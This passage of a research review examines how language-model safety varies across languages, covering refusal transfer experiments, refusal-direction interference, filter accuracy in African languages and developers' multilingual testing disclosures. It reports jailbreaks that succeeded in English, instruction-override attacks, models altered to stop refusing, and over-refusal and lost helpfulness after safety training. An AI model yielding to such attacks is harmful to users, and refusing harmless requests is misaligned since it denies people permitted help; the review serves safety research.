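For a user this kind of safety is worth little, since the same model would also fail to answer a harmless question.

Local development didn't guarantee cultural awareness either. Most of the local models identified fewer than 15% of the cultural problems in their own country's cases, and several identified none. Counting only the replies that engaged with the request barely changed the ranking.

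### Ten languages with human reviewers

AI graders marked most of the answers in these studies, but *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results that people checked in every language. The government institutes behind the exercise tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the results are partly out of date. Translators and reviewers prepared more than 6,000 new prompts in nine languages, which with the English originals made ten languages in all.

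Reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and Model B 73.7%, though the report doesn't identify which model is which. Most other languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese trailed English, as did Kiswahili, so a large supply of text didn't remove the gap.

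Results varied with the subject of the request. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override a model's instructions, and at least one model responded acceptably to only about 50% of these in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best language by about eight points for Model A and 14 points for Model B, often because the model gave the information after a warning. For Cantonese, which neither company listed as a supported language, reviewers found about as many cases where only the English answer failed as where only the Cantonese one did. However, the Cantonese test covered only privacy and intellectual property, where models did comparatively well in most languages.

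The two models again differed from each other more than most of the languages did. In Kiswahili, their scores on the same category were up to 31 points apart. This suggests that the shortage of Kiswahili text isn't the whole explanation, since it should have caused both companies similar trouble.

Because an acceptable answer also had to be relevant, harmless nonsense could lower a language's score. Reviewers found more made-up and garbled answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One Telugu question about a Japanese family produced a reply that switched into English and described the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

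### African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the African tests, with about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu. The team began with situations set in the relevant countries and wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each, so a model that reacts only to a sensitive setting will get half of them wrong. Native speakers checked the situations, labels and translations. The team used xAI's Grok 3 to write the situations, partly because other models sometimes refused to produce scenarios on sensitive subjects.

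Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were too poor to be useful, rather than because they refused. This matches the comprehension problem that Anyanwu and colleagues found in Yoruba. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, before any safety training, a model's refusal rate in Hausa made it look very safe, but nearly all its refusals were low quality because it wrote Hausa badly.

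The filters that companies place around models were no better. Azime and colleagues had several specialised filter models sort prompts into safe and unsafe. In the African languages, nearly half of the filters scored about 53% or less, where 100% is perfect. That is close to guessing, because the set contains roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. General-purpose models did better, but those best at spotting unsafe prompts often had the largest gap between English and the African languages. If a company relies on a filter to make up for a model that is weak in one of these languages, the filter may therefore be weak in that language too.

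Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much more dramatic drop in refusals, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Language | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| English | about 90% |
| Yoruba | about 55% |
| Igbo | about 50% |
| Hausa | about 40% |
| Igala | about 35% |

Igala has about two million speakers and very little digital text, so the data explanation predicts its last place. But the test has only 14 prompts per language, so one answer changes a refusal rate by seven points and could account for the difference between Hausa and Igala.

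The design also biases the comparison against the African languages. The English requests were direct, while the others used stories, history or folklore as framing. Faruna argues that the language mattered more than the framing, and writes that Gemini also refused most framed requests in English, but gives no figure for them. The software that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as an apology or "I cannot", so it could record a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this weakness, and documents four cases in which the model gave harmful help, one in each African language.

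The headline measure, which is meant to show the share of English refusals lost in another language, is also miscalculated. The refusal rate was 90% in English and 35% in Igala, so the share lost would be 1 − 35/90, or about 61%. The published figure of 0.55 is the difference between the two rates. The test is best read as a sign that Gemini's safeguards can fail in these languages, but it gives little information about how often they do.

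Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied models' internal activations, which avoided the problem of grading answers. To build their question set, LoDNA, they had native speakers correct translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrite each one to sound natural in the local culture. They gave these questions to models with seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and measured how far the activations moved along the English refusal direction.

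The team expressed the movement in each African language as a percentage of the movement in English. For the translated questions, 11 of the 12 published combinations of three models and four languages were below 10%. Six of those were negative, meaning the activations moved slightly the wrong way. The exception was Swahili in Meta's Llama, at 27%. Swahili's figure was negative in both Mistral and Qwen2.5, so the amount of Swahili text in the world can't explain the difference between the models, but what each company did with that text might.

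Questions rewritten to fit the local culture produced almost the same pattern inside the models as translated ones, and both patterns were far from the English one. This suggests that the weak internal signal came mainly from the language itself and less from unfamiliar local references. But Oppong and colleagues didn't grade the models' answers, so the weak signal doesn't prove that a model would have given a harmful one. A small model that can't understand a question in Twi would also show a weak signal.

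Support for African languages doesn't by itself make a model safe. Anyanwu and colleagues tested Aya 101, which its developers trained explicitly on African languages. It gave harmful answers to 60% of the English prompts, the highest rate in the study, and understood only 28% of the Yoruba ones.

### Chinese models in Chinese and English

The comparison most relevant to the regulator explanation is between Chinese and English in models from Chinese companies. The best-known example is Colville's 2025 test for the China Media Project. He held conversations about suicide with DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 through their public websites and apps. In each language, he asked eleven questions that began innocently and became steadily more worrying.

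All three chatbots urged him to seek help as soon as the questions turned dark, and they listed emergency numbers in China or the United States. None of them encouraged suicidal thoughts. He also tried a known way around safeguards, which failed with all three in Chinese. In English, DeepSeek and Ernie gave detailed dangerous information, followed by warnings, but Doubao did not.

Colville's eleven questions can show very little. They formed a single conversation, so they aren't eleven separate trials, and only one approach got past the safeguards. In effect, Colville tried that approach six times, on three chatbots in two languages, and it worked twice, both times in English. If language made no difference, two successes would still both fall in English one time in five. The refusals in Chinese may also have come from a filter in the service.

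The result shows that these services could fail in English, but it doesn't show that regulation made the Chinese versions safer. China's testing standard barely covered suicide, so a company's concern for its main customers is at least as good an explanation.

On harmful requests in Chinese, where any strong protection from Chinese rules should show up, two Chinese models did no better than GPT-5.2, an American model whose developer doesn't need the CAC's approval. Ma and colleagues gave five models 100 difficult prompts from a Chinese safety test called Flames. GPT-5.2 and China's Doubao 1.8 each answered 79% safely, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL at 77%, Gemini 3 Pro at 74% and Grok 4.1 Fast at 65%. The sample is small, and Ma and colleagues removed prompts that an earlier Qwen model handled easily, which could have put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage.

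Smaller Chinese models did much worse. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CSSBench*, tested ten of them, none larger than eight billion parameters, on about 900 harmful requests in Chinese, disguised in ways that are common on the Chinese internet. Their overall harmful-response rates ranged from 31% to 47%. The breakdown by subject is more revealing:

| Subject | Lowest rate among the ten models | Highest rate |
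|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 53% | 77% |
| Fraud and hate | 34% | 54% |
| Public and political safety | 32% | 43% |
| Illegal activities | 27% | 44% |
| Health misinformation | 11% | 27% |
| Privacy | 5% | 14% |

Every model's safeguards were weakest on adult content. Safeguards on political requests were about as weak as those on other illegal activities. Pornography and political content both belong to the first group of risks in China's national standard, and regulators have run campaigns against pornography. If developers had trained these models mainly to satisfy the regulator, adult content should have been among the subjects with the strongest safeguards.

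These results support only limited conclusions. Zhou and colleagues ran the weights on their own computers, but the Chinese rules apply to public services, so a company could leave a small downloadable model less protected than its chatbot. The disguises may also hide some subjects better than others. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The six subject rates for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B average 31%, and each subject has about the same number of requests, but the overall rate is given as 41%. The study also didn't test the models in English, so it doesn't show whether they were safer in Chinese.

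Ma and colleagues compared the two languages as part of an 18-language test, but they asked each model to judge whether someone else's prompt or answer was harmful, as a content filter would. A model can recognise a harmful request when asked to judge it and still comply when a user makes it.

The team used two sets of material. One covers general harms in 17 languages. The other covers 13 languages and draws on the AI rules and safety guidelines of countries where people speak them. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how much harmful material a model catches with how often its alarms are correct. These are the scores for judging prompts:

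| Model | General harms, English | General harms, Chinese | Regional rules, English | Regional rules, Chinese | Regional rules, 13-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

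All five models, including the two Chinese ones, did slightly better on general harms in English than in Chinese. Scores also varied little across the other languages. For most models, scores in Arabic, Hindi and Thai were within a few hundredths of those in French and German. A model's ability to recognise openly harmful prompts therefore seems to carry over well among languages with a reasonable amount of text.

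Regional rules were harder for every model except GPT-5.2. Ma and colleagues attribute the weakest results to "lower-resource or culturally distinct" settings such as Hindi and Japanese. GPT-5.2 did score lowest in Japanese, at 0.74, but there is abundant text in Japanese, and Doubao scored higher in Japanese than it did on average.

Results on the regional rules don't clearly show a home advantage for the Chinese companies. Doubao scored 0.12 higher in Chinese than its average and Qwen 0.11 higher, but Grok was also 0.09 above its average in Chinese and Gemini 0.06, so the Chinese prompts may just have been easier. When the models judged answers instead of prompts, Grok had the largest lead in Chinese.

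## Whether refusal training in one language protects users of another

Uneven safety training across languages does little harm if refusals that a model learns in one language also work in the others. Tests of finished models can't show whether they do, because companies rarely disclose which languages they trained on. Experiments in which researchers chose the training languages themselves suggest that refusals carry over well between languages a model handles well, and much less reliably into languages it can barely handle.

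### The RefusEU experiment

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most direct test with RefusEU, their set of preference pairs in 12 European languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

They started with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, in versions that other developers had altered so that they no longer refused reliably. The team then gave each model preference training on one of four sets of examples. Afterwards it tested each model on 1,400 new harmful prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. The table gives the harmful-response rates:

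| Training set | Examples | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered model) | 0 | 59.38% | 58.99% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 3.29% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.89% | 2.01% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52% | 5.98% | 0.47% | 0.77% |

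The larger model's rate of harmful answers in the low-resource languages was 9.06% after English-only training and 0.77% after balanced training. The gap was widest in Slovenian, where the model answered 19.80% of the 1,400 prompts harmfully (about 277) after English-only training and 1.47% (about 21) after balanced training.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough to make other languages safe. This holds for the larger model, but English-only training still removed most of its harmful answers in other languages. The altered model had given about 1,026 harmful answers in Slovenian, and English examples alone removed nearly three-quarters of them. Across the six low-resource languages, the rate of harmful answers fell by 87%, although the model saw no safety examples in any of those languages.

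Refusals also carried over from other languages to English. The 70B model trained on every language except English gave harmful answers to 2.4% of English prompts, down from 81% before training.

This may look easier than it is because Meta had already given both models safety training. The later alteration may have left much of that training intact, so the new examples may have partly restored old refusals. A model that had never learned to refuse might need more examples, or examples in more languages.

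### Why balanced training may not be the reason

The smaller model gave nearly the opposite result. Of the four training sets, the balanced one left it with the highest average rate, 3.52%, compared with 2.52% after English-only training. The paper reports that balanced training worked best for both models, but in its figures the 8B model did best when only English was left out.

The balanced training set also had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so its advantage in the 70B model could come from more examples rather than more languages. A fairer test would compare 34,668 English examples with the same number spread over 12 languages.

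Some of the differences may be chance. Adding English to the other 11 languages increased the number of examples by only 9%, yet the 70B model's harmful-response rate in Polish fell from 8.25% to 0.55%. The 11 languages already included Polish, so it is hard to see why English examples would make such a difference. Because the team reports a single result for each training set, readers can't tell how much the rates would vary if it repeated the training.

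After English-only training, the 8B model had low rates of harmful answers, but it replied in the right language to only about half of the prompts in low-resource languages, and to 23% of those in Slovak. Across the low-resource languages, the share was 70% after balanced training and almost 100% for Meta's original model. A refusal in English still withholds harmful help, so it counts as safe, but it is of little use to someone who has asked about suicide in Slovak and doesn't read English. For comparison, the team also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which gave harmful answers to at most 2% of prompts in every language but nearly always refused with the same English sentence, even when the prompt was in German.

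RefusEU can't show whether the trained models became too cautious. Every preferred answer in the set is a refusal, and the team did not test the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%. The scores give some reason to suspect over-refusal. Meta's original 8B model answered 18.5% of the low-resource prompts harmfully, while a few thousand English examples brought the altered version down to 3.3%. The model may have learned to refuse anything that resembled the training prompts, which came from the same process as the test prompts. The same two classifiers also helped select the training pairs and grade the final answers.

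### Training in one language at a time

The team also trained the 8B model separately in each of the other 11 languages. These runs are easier to compare because each used 2,889 examples. The table shows harmful-response rates for five of the 12 training languages:

| Training language | English prompts | Polish prompts | Latvian prompts | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
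| French | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| German | 3.9% | 2.9% | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 3.4% | 19.6% | 8.1% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 33.0% | 8.1% | 20.8% |

Training in English protected users better than training in their own language for seven of the 11 languages (Latvian, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian). A developer who can produce only a few thousand examples might therefore protect Latvian speakers better by writing the examples in English, at least with a small model that knows English far better than Latvian.

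The quality of the examples could be part of the reason. A reviewer read machine translations of 100 pairs in each language and judged the rejected answer dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones, so the Latvian set gave the model a weaker contrast between good and bad answers. But the count for French was also 63, and French training carried over almost as well as English. The model's proficiency in the training language seems to matter more.

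Krasnodębska and colleagues also report better transfer between related languages. Training in Czech left a rate of 3.9% in closely related Polish and 15.5% in Italian. But relatedness doesn't guarantee protection. Training in Slovak left a rate of 17.1% in Slovenian, another Slavic language, and only 7.1% in French.

These results count against the idea that safety training mostly benefits the language it is done in. They also show that the choice of training language matters, which a simple version of the shared-mechanism explanation would not predict.

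### The pattern behind refusals

Work on the models' internal activity helps explain why refusals carry over. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions, the patterns in a model's activations linked to refusing, were roughly parallel across languages. To see whether English was special, they also derived the direction from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. When they interfered with any one of these directions, the model largely stopped refusing in every language in which it had refused reliably. Interfering with the Chinese direction was about as effective as interfering with the English one.

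This shows that existing refusals in many languages depend on the same internal pattern. The models had already been through their developers' safety training, possibly in several languages, so the result doesn't show whether training in one language is enough to create refusals in another. Experiments such as RefusEU are better evidence on that question.

The shared pattern also doesn't make every language equally safe. Wang's team put 572 translated harmful prompts to three models before interfering with them, and measured how often they complied:

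| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

According to the team, the differences arise because harmful and harmless prompts are less well separated outside English, so a harmful prompt is less likely to trigger the refusal pattern.

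Alibaba's Qwen2.5 complied more often in Chinese than in English. The prompts were translated from English, which may put every other language at a disadvantage. Still, if Alibaba had done its safety training mainly in Chinese and English speakers were protected only by what carried over, one would expect the model to comply more often in English.

### Where transfer breaks down

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text. Ivanova later extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The results suggest that languages fall along a range, with no sharp line between those that share the pattern and those that don't:

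| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

A separation score of 1 would mean the two groups are completely distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The middle column overstates the danger because it counts every answer that isn't a refusal, including garbled or irrelevant ones, which are probably common in Tajik and Bashkir.

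Refusal transferred better from English than from Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova strengthened the English refusal pattern while the model read harmful prompts in the other languages. The share it failed to refuse fell from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This could therefore give some protection even in the languages where the model refused least. The patterns derived from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, because the model almost never refuses in those two, so there is little refusal behavior to transfer.

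The results for Belarusian were much closer to those for English than to those for the other two languages, although Belarusian also has little text. Its close relationship to Russian may help, since a model trained on a lot of Russian can probably understand much Belarusian. If so, the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to whether refusals will carry over to it, and the amount in its whole language family may be a better one.

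The failures in Bashkir and Tajik may also depend on which layer Ivanova used. She took the pattern from a layer that worked for English, but the signal most resembled the English one in later layers for Bashkir and earlier layers for Tajik. A usable pattern might therefore exist elsewhere in the model. The study covers only one model, and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Persian. Using LoDNA, Oppong and colleagues found weak signals in African languages, which is consistent with Ivanova's results, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

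### Shared safety pathways

Other researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that carry refusals from one language to another. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looked for individual neurons that matter for safety in several languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026) traced the connections between safety-related neurons in neighbouring layers, and compared these pathways for English with those for nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Nepali.

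Languages that shared more pathways with English were generally safer. Interfering with the shared pathways greatly increased harmful answers, while interfering with the same number of random pathways changed little. The team argues that poor comprehension can't fully explain unsafe answers, because a model may answer a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and still comply with a harmful request in it. In their view, the model understands the language, but the request doesn't activate the pathways that lead to a refusal. The argument is only partly convincing, since a model can understand a simple factual question and still miss what makes another request dangerous.

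The researchers then trained only the parts of the model that belong to the English safety pathways, less than 1% of its parameters. A simple approximation shows why English examples may or may not help another language. Let **g**(E) be the direction in which English examples push the shared pathways during training, and **g**(L) the direction in which examples in the other language push them. For a small training step of size η, the change in the model's error on refusals in the other language is roughly

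−η [ **g**(E) · **g**(L) + α |**g**(L)|² ]

where α is the weight given to examples in that language. A negative result means that the model improves. The first term helps only if the two languages push the model in similar directions, and does harm if they push in opposite ones. The second term can never do harm. English examples are therefore a gamble on similarity, while examples in the language itself should help regardless.

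The experiments fit this account. The first two columns of results are average harmful-response rates on MultiJail, the test set of translated harmful requests, and the last two are rates on AdvBench-x, a similar multilingual set:

| Model | MultiJail, English-only training | MultiJail, mixed languages | AdvBench-x, English-only training | AdvBench-x, mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.87% | 2.29% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
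| Qwen3 8B | 23.39% | 8.29% | 5.88% | 1.82% |

English-only training came close to mixed training on MultiJail for Gemma, whose untrained rate was 12.32%, but fell far short for Qwen3. The mixed set adds translations of the English examples, so it is probably larger than the English-only set, as in RefusEU. But the difference between the two models suggests that how far refusals carry over depends on the model as well as the languages.

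A developer doesn't necessarily need training examples in every language. The team left one language at a time out of Gemma's training, then tested the model in that language. On MultiJail, the rate of unsafe responses in the omitted language fell on average from 10.10% to 3.87%. It fell from 13.65% to 2.86% in Nepali, but only from 13.02% to 7.30% in Bengali.

### Refusing too much, and helping less

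Unlike RefusEU, the pathway study checked for over-refusal, using XSTest, a set of harmless questions. The refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3 8B. The team's conclusion that its method does not cause excessive refusals is fair for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen3 refused more than three times as many harmless questions as before. XSTest was written in English, and the study gives no breakdown by language, so the effect on speakers of Swahili or Nepali is unknown.

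Safety training can also make a model less helpful without making it refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss by comparing versions of the same model with and without working safety training. They gave both harmless questions that sounded sensitive and had another AI model pick the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" in a language is how often the version without safety training won.

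In most of the four large models tested, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Many languages also gained less protection from it. Often neither version of a model refused, but the safety-trained one gave less practical detail. Even in languages with plenty of text, such as Chinese, most of the models lost more helpfulness than in English for about the same protection. Incomplete transfer may therefore make a model more cautious where it shouldn't be, as well as less cautious overall.

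*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that later training on harmless material usually changes a model's safety behaviour more when the material is in a language other than English. In two-thirds of cases, compliance with harmful requests rose more in the language of the new material than in the English-only baseline. A company that adapts a model for Thai customers but tests it only in English could miss this increase. Some Qwen models instead refused more often, although for the smallest one this may have been a sign that the model was breaking down.

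### From Chinese refusals to English users

The most important case for market-specific alignment is a model that learned to refuse mainly from Chinese examples. A limited search of the literature found no experiment that taught a model to refuse only in Chinese and then tested it in English. It also found none on whether political refusals carry over between the two languages, so the answer has to come from related evidence.

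The closest experiment used a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests in one language to train it in others. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The student was given a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher was given it in Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then made the student's answers more like the teacher's, so no one had to write example refusals.

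The team repeated the experiment on Qwen3 8B with Chinese instead of English as the teacher's language, and Chinese worked almost as well. The untrained model's failure rate on MultiJail, averaged over ten languages, was 21.7%. Training with English reduced it to about 10%, and training with Chinese reduced it to between 10.7% and 11.8%, depending on the version of the method.

Those rates count unusable answers as failures along with harmful ones, which matters most in Swahili. With English as the teacher's language, one version still failed on 63.8% of the Swahili requests, but 6.7% of its answers were harmful and 57.1% were unusable. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so the experiment didn't test Chinese-only training. It shows that Chinese can guide a model's refusals in other languages, but not that English speakers would be safe if a developer never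 trained in English.

Yoon and colleagues provide a rare hint of how a Chinese company divides its effort. They trained two copies of Qwen3 8B from the version that had learned only from bulk text. Both copies got the same 60,000 general examples in six languages. One then got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 ordinary ones. The table compares the safety cost of this training with that of Alibaba's released Qwen3 32B, for which the researchers used a version with its refusals disabled as the comparison:

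| Language | Qwen3 8B, English safety data only | Released Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

In this model family the cost is lower outside English, which Yoon and colleagues take to mean that the safety training has less effect in other languages. Chinese resembles the other non-English languages when the safety data is only in English, but it resembles English in the released model. They attribute this to "Chinese-intensive alignment" by Alibaba.

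That is plausible, but it is an inference from two models of different sizes, measured in different ways. A larger model might carry refusals from English into Chinese more easily, but size alone would not obviously explain why the gap between Chinese and English shrank by 14.6 points while the gaps for Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai shrank by 3 to 6. If the inference is right, Alibaba put substantial safety work into English and Chinese and much less into other languages. That could reflect China's rules, the company's largest groups of users, or the data it had available.

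For general harms, refusals learned in Chinese should mostly protect people who write in English. A Chinese developer's model is usually proficient in both languages, and harmful requests are easiest to distinguish in English. In RefusEU, the harmful-response rate in English was 1.1% after French-only training, and such a model's proficiency in Chinese is probably closer to its proficiency in French than in Latvian. Users of Tajik or Yoruba could expect far less protection, whether the developer trained in Chinese or in English.

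It is harder to predict whether political refusals transfer between languages, because the experiments on transfer all used general harms. A refusal depends on the model recognising a request as one to refuse and then on the refusal pattern itself, which seems to be shared between languages. Recognition probably transfers too for weapons or fraud, since texts in most languages treat them as harmful. But English texts mostly treat a petition or a strike as ordinary politics, so a model trained in Chinese to refuse help with one might not refuse in English.

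Chinese models refuse most requests in English for help with political activity in China. If those refusals carried over from Chinese, a company that wanted a more open English version would have to train the model to answer such requests in English. That training might not carry over to Chinese. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, but the resulting model, R1 1776, still refused many political requests in Chinese.

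## Which languages developers train and test, and what laws outside China require

Refusals carry over well only between languages a model handles well, so speakers of other languages depend on the safety work developers do in their languages. Companies don't publish how they divide post-training between languages, so outsiders have to infer it, mostly from the languages in which companies report safety tests. Companies report tests in a small share of the languages their models can answer in, and no regulator's demands explain the choice of languages well. Laws outside China mostly leave that choice to the companies.

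### What the industry reports about its training

The most direct statement still comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose July 2026 brief says that safety training is rare outside English. The Forum is well placed to know, since its members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the brief cites no evidence, gives no figures, and does not specify whether the claim covers only the Forum's members or developers in general.

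"Rare" could also describe both a developer that writes 2% of its refusal examples in French, Hindi and Chinese and one that writes none. The difference matters because in the RefusEU experiment, fewer than 3,000 examples in one language greatly changed a model's behaviour.

Safety testing is also limited in most languages. According to the Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests of whether models help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks are mostly in English. Testing in other languages is hard partly because reviewers need to know both the subject and the language, such as chemistry and Korean for a chemical weapons test in Korean. The test questions can also contain dangerous details, which could leak through an outside translator or translation service.

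Regulation can push this work towards English. The Forum warns that American arms and export rules may apply to the test questions, which would limit who can see them in other countries. A company might need legal clearance before asking native speakers abroad to check its questions on biological weapons.

The Forum suggests that developers sort languages into tiers, with full testing for a few, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends choosing the top tier by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. These criteria don't include a market's commercial value or its regulator, but members may choose their languages differently because the criteria are only recommendations.

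### What developers publish about their tests

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, names the languages of its main harm tests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The two products share the same weights and differ in the safeguards around them. Anthropic tested their knowledge in many more languages than their safety:

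| Test | Languages | Result across all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | 7 | 94.67% harmless responses |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 7 | 0% refused |
| General knowledge | 42 | 94.0% correct |
| Knowledge tied to Indian culture | 11 | 93.0% correct |

Pooled results can hide poor performance in one language, as they can under China's national standard. If each of the seven languages supplied a seventh of the harmful requests, the overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean that the model failed on 37% of requests in one language and on none in the other six. The languages probably differ much less than that, but the published figure isn't enough to rule it out. Anthropic does explain which subjects, chiefly illegal drugs, made the model do worse than its predecessor, so it should be able to do the same for languages. Two months earlier, the Frontier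 Model Forum had recommended reporting results by language, although its advice concerned tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

Pooling matters less in Anthropic's own app, where the company's system prompt raised the harmless-response rate to 99.53%. If all the remaining failures were in one language, that language's failure rate would be about 3.3%. Businesses that build on the model without such a prompt get the weaker protection, unless Anthropic's other filters catch the harmful answers.

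Anthropic may have chosen its seven test languages for variety, since they use six different scripts. Regulation explains the choice poorly. Anthropic did not offer Claude in mainland China or Russia in 2025, so it is unlikely to test Mandarin and Russian to satisfy regulators there. Market size doesn't fit well either, because Spanish is missing and has around half a billion speakers.

The knowledge test covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but the main harm tests include no low-resource language. If a model understood those three languages well, weak safeguards in them would be more dangerous.

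OpenAI has been less specific. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes tests of disallowed content that cover "multiple languages", with an AI model grading the answers. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported results on conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on older tests. A test built this way probably contains the most material in the languages with the most users, so commercial importance could shape the test even if nobody at the company intended this.

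OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes filters, models that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI tested them in 14 languages using translated exam questions, which it cautioned did not directly assess how well the models classify content. A filter could do well on a history exam in Swahili and still miss a threat written in Swahili. Results from alignment tests also may not carry over to untested languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

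Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro covers multilingual safety in one line, which gives the change since the previous model. DeepSeek published considerably more that year. The safety report accompanying its R1 paper in *Nature* describes a Chinese and English test set that the company translated into 50 languages, and gives results with and without the filters in its service. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of filter models that it says support 119 languages.

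DeepSeek tested safety in 50 languages, few of which matter to the CAC. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese companies check only what their regulator asks for. However, the test used translated questions, so it would have missed many local harms, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its models to be safe in those languages.

None of these documents shows which languages get most of the training effort. A company might train a model to refuse in 30 languages and publish results for seven, or train mostly in English and rely on that training to carry over to other languages. Outside testers such as Ma and colleagues can provide some of the missing results, but they too can measure only the finished models.

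### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, companies at the India AI Impact Summit announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the main international promise on multilingual testing. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) names 11 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. No Chinese company is on the list, and neither is xAI or Mistral, whose models gave some of the most uneven or least safe results in recent multilingual tests.

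The companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), organisations and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Participants keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

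This wording is weak partly because it covers only testing, so a company could find a failure in Marathi and not fix it. It also refers to general performance, so a company could keep the promise by checking whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Marathi, without ever asking it for help with fraud. The Asia Group reports that the usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but mentions no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7.

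India's minister for electronics and IT was not very precise about the promises either. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced two commitments and then listed four, three of which were versions of the one on languages.

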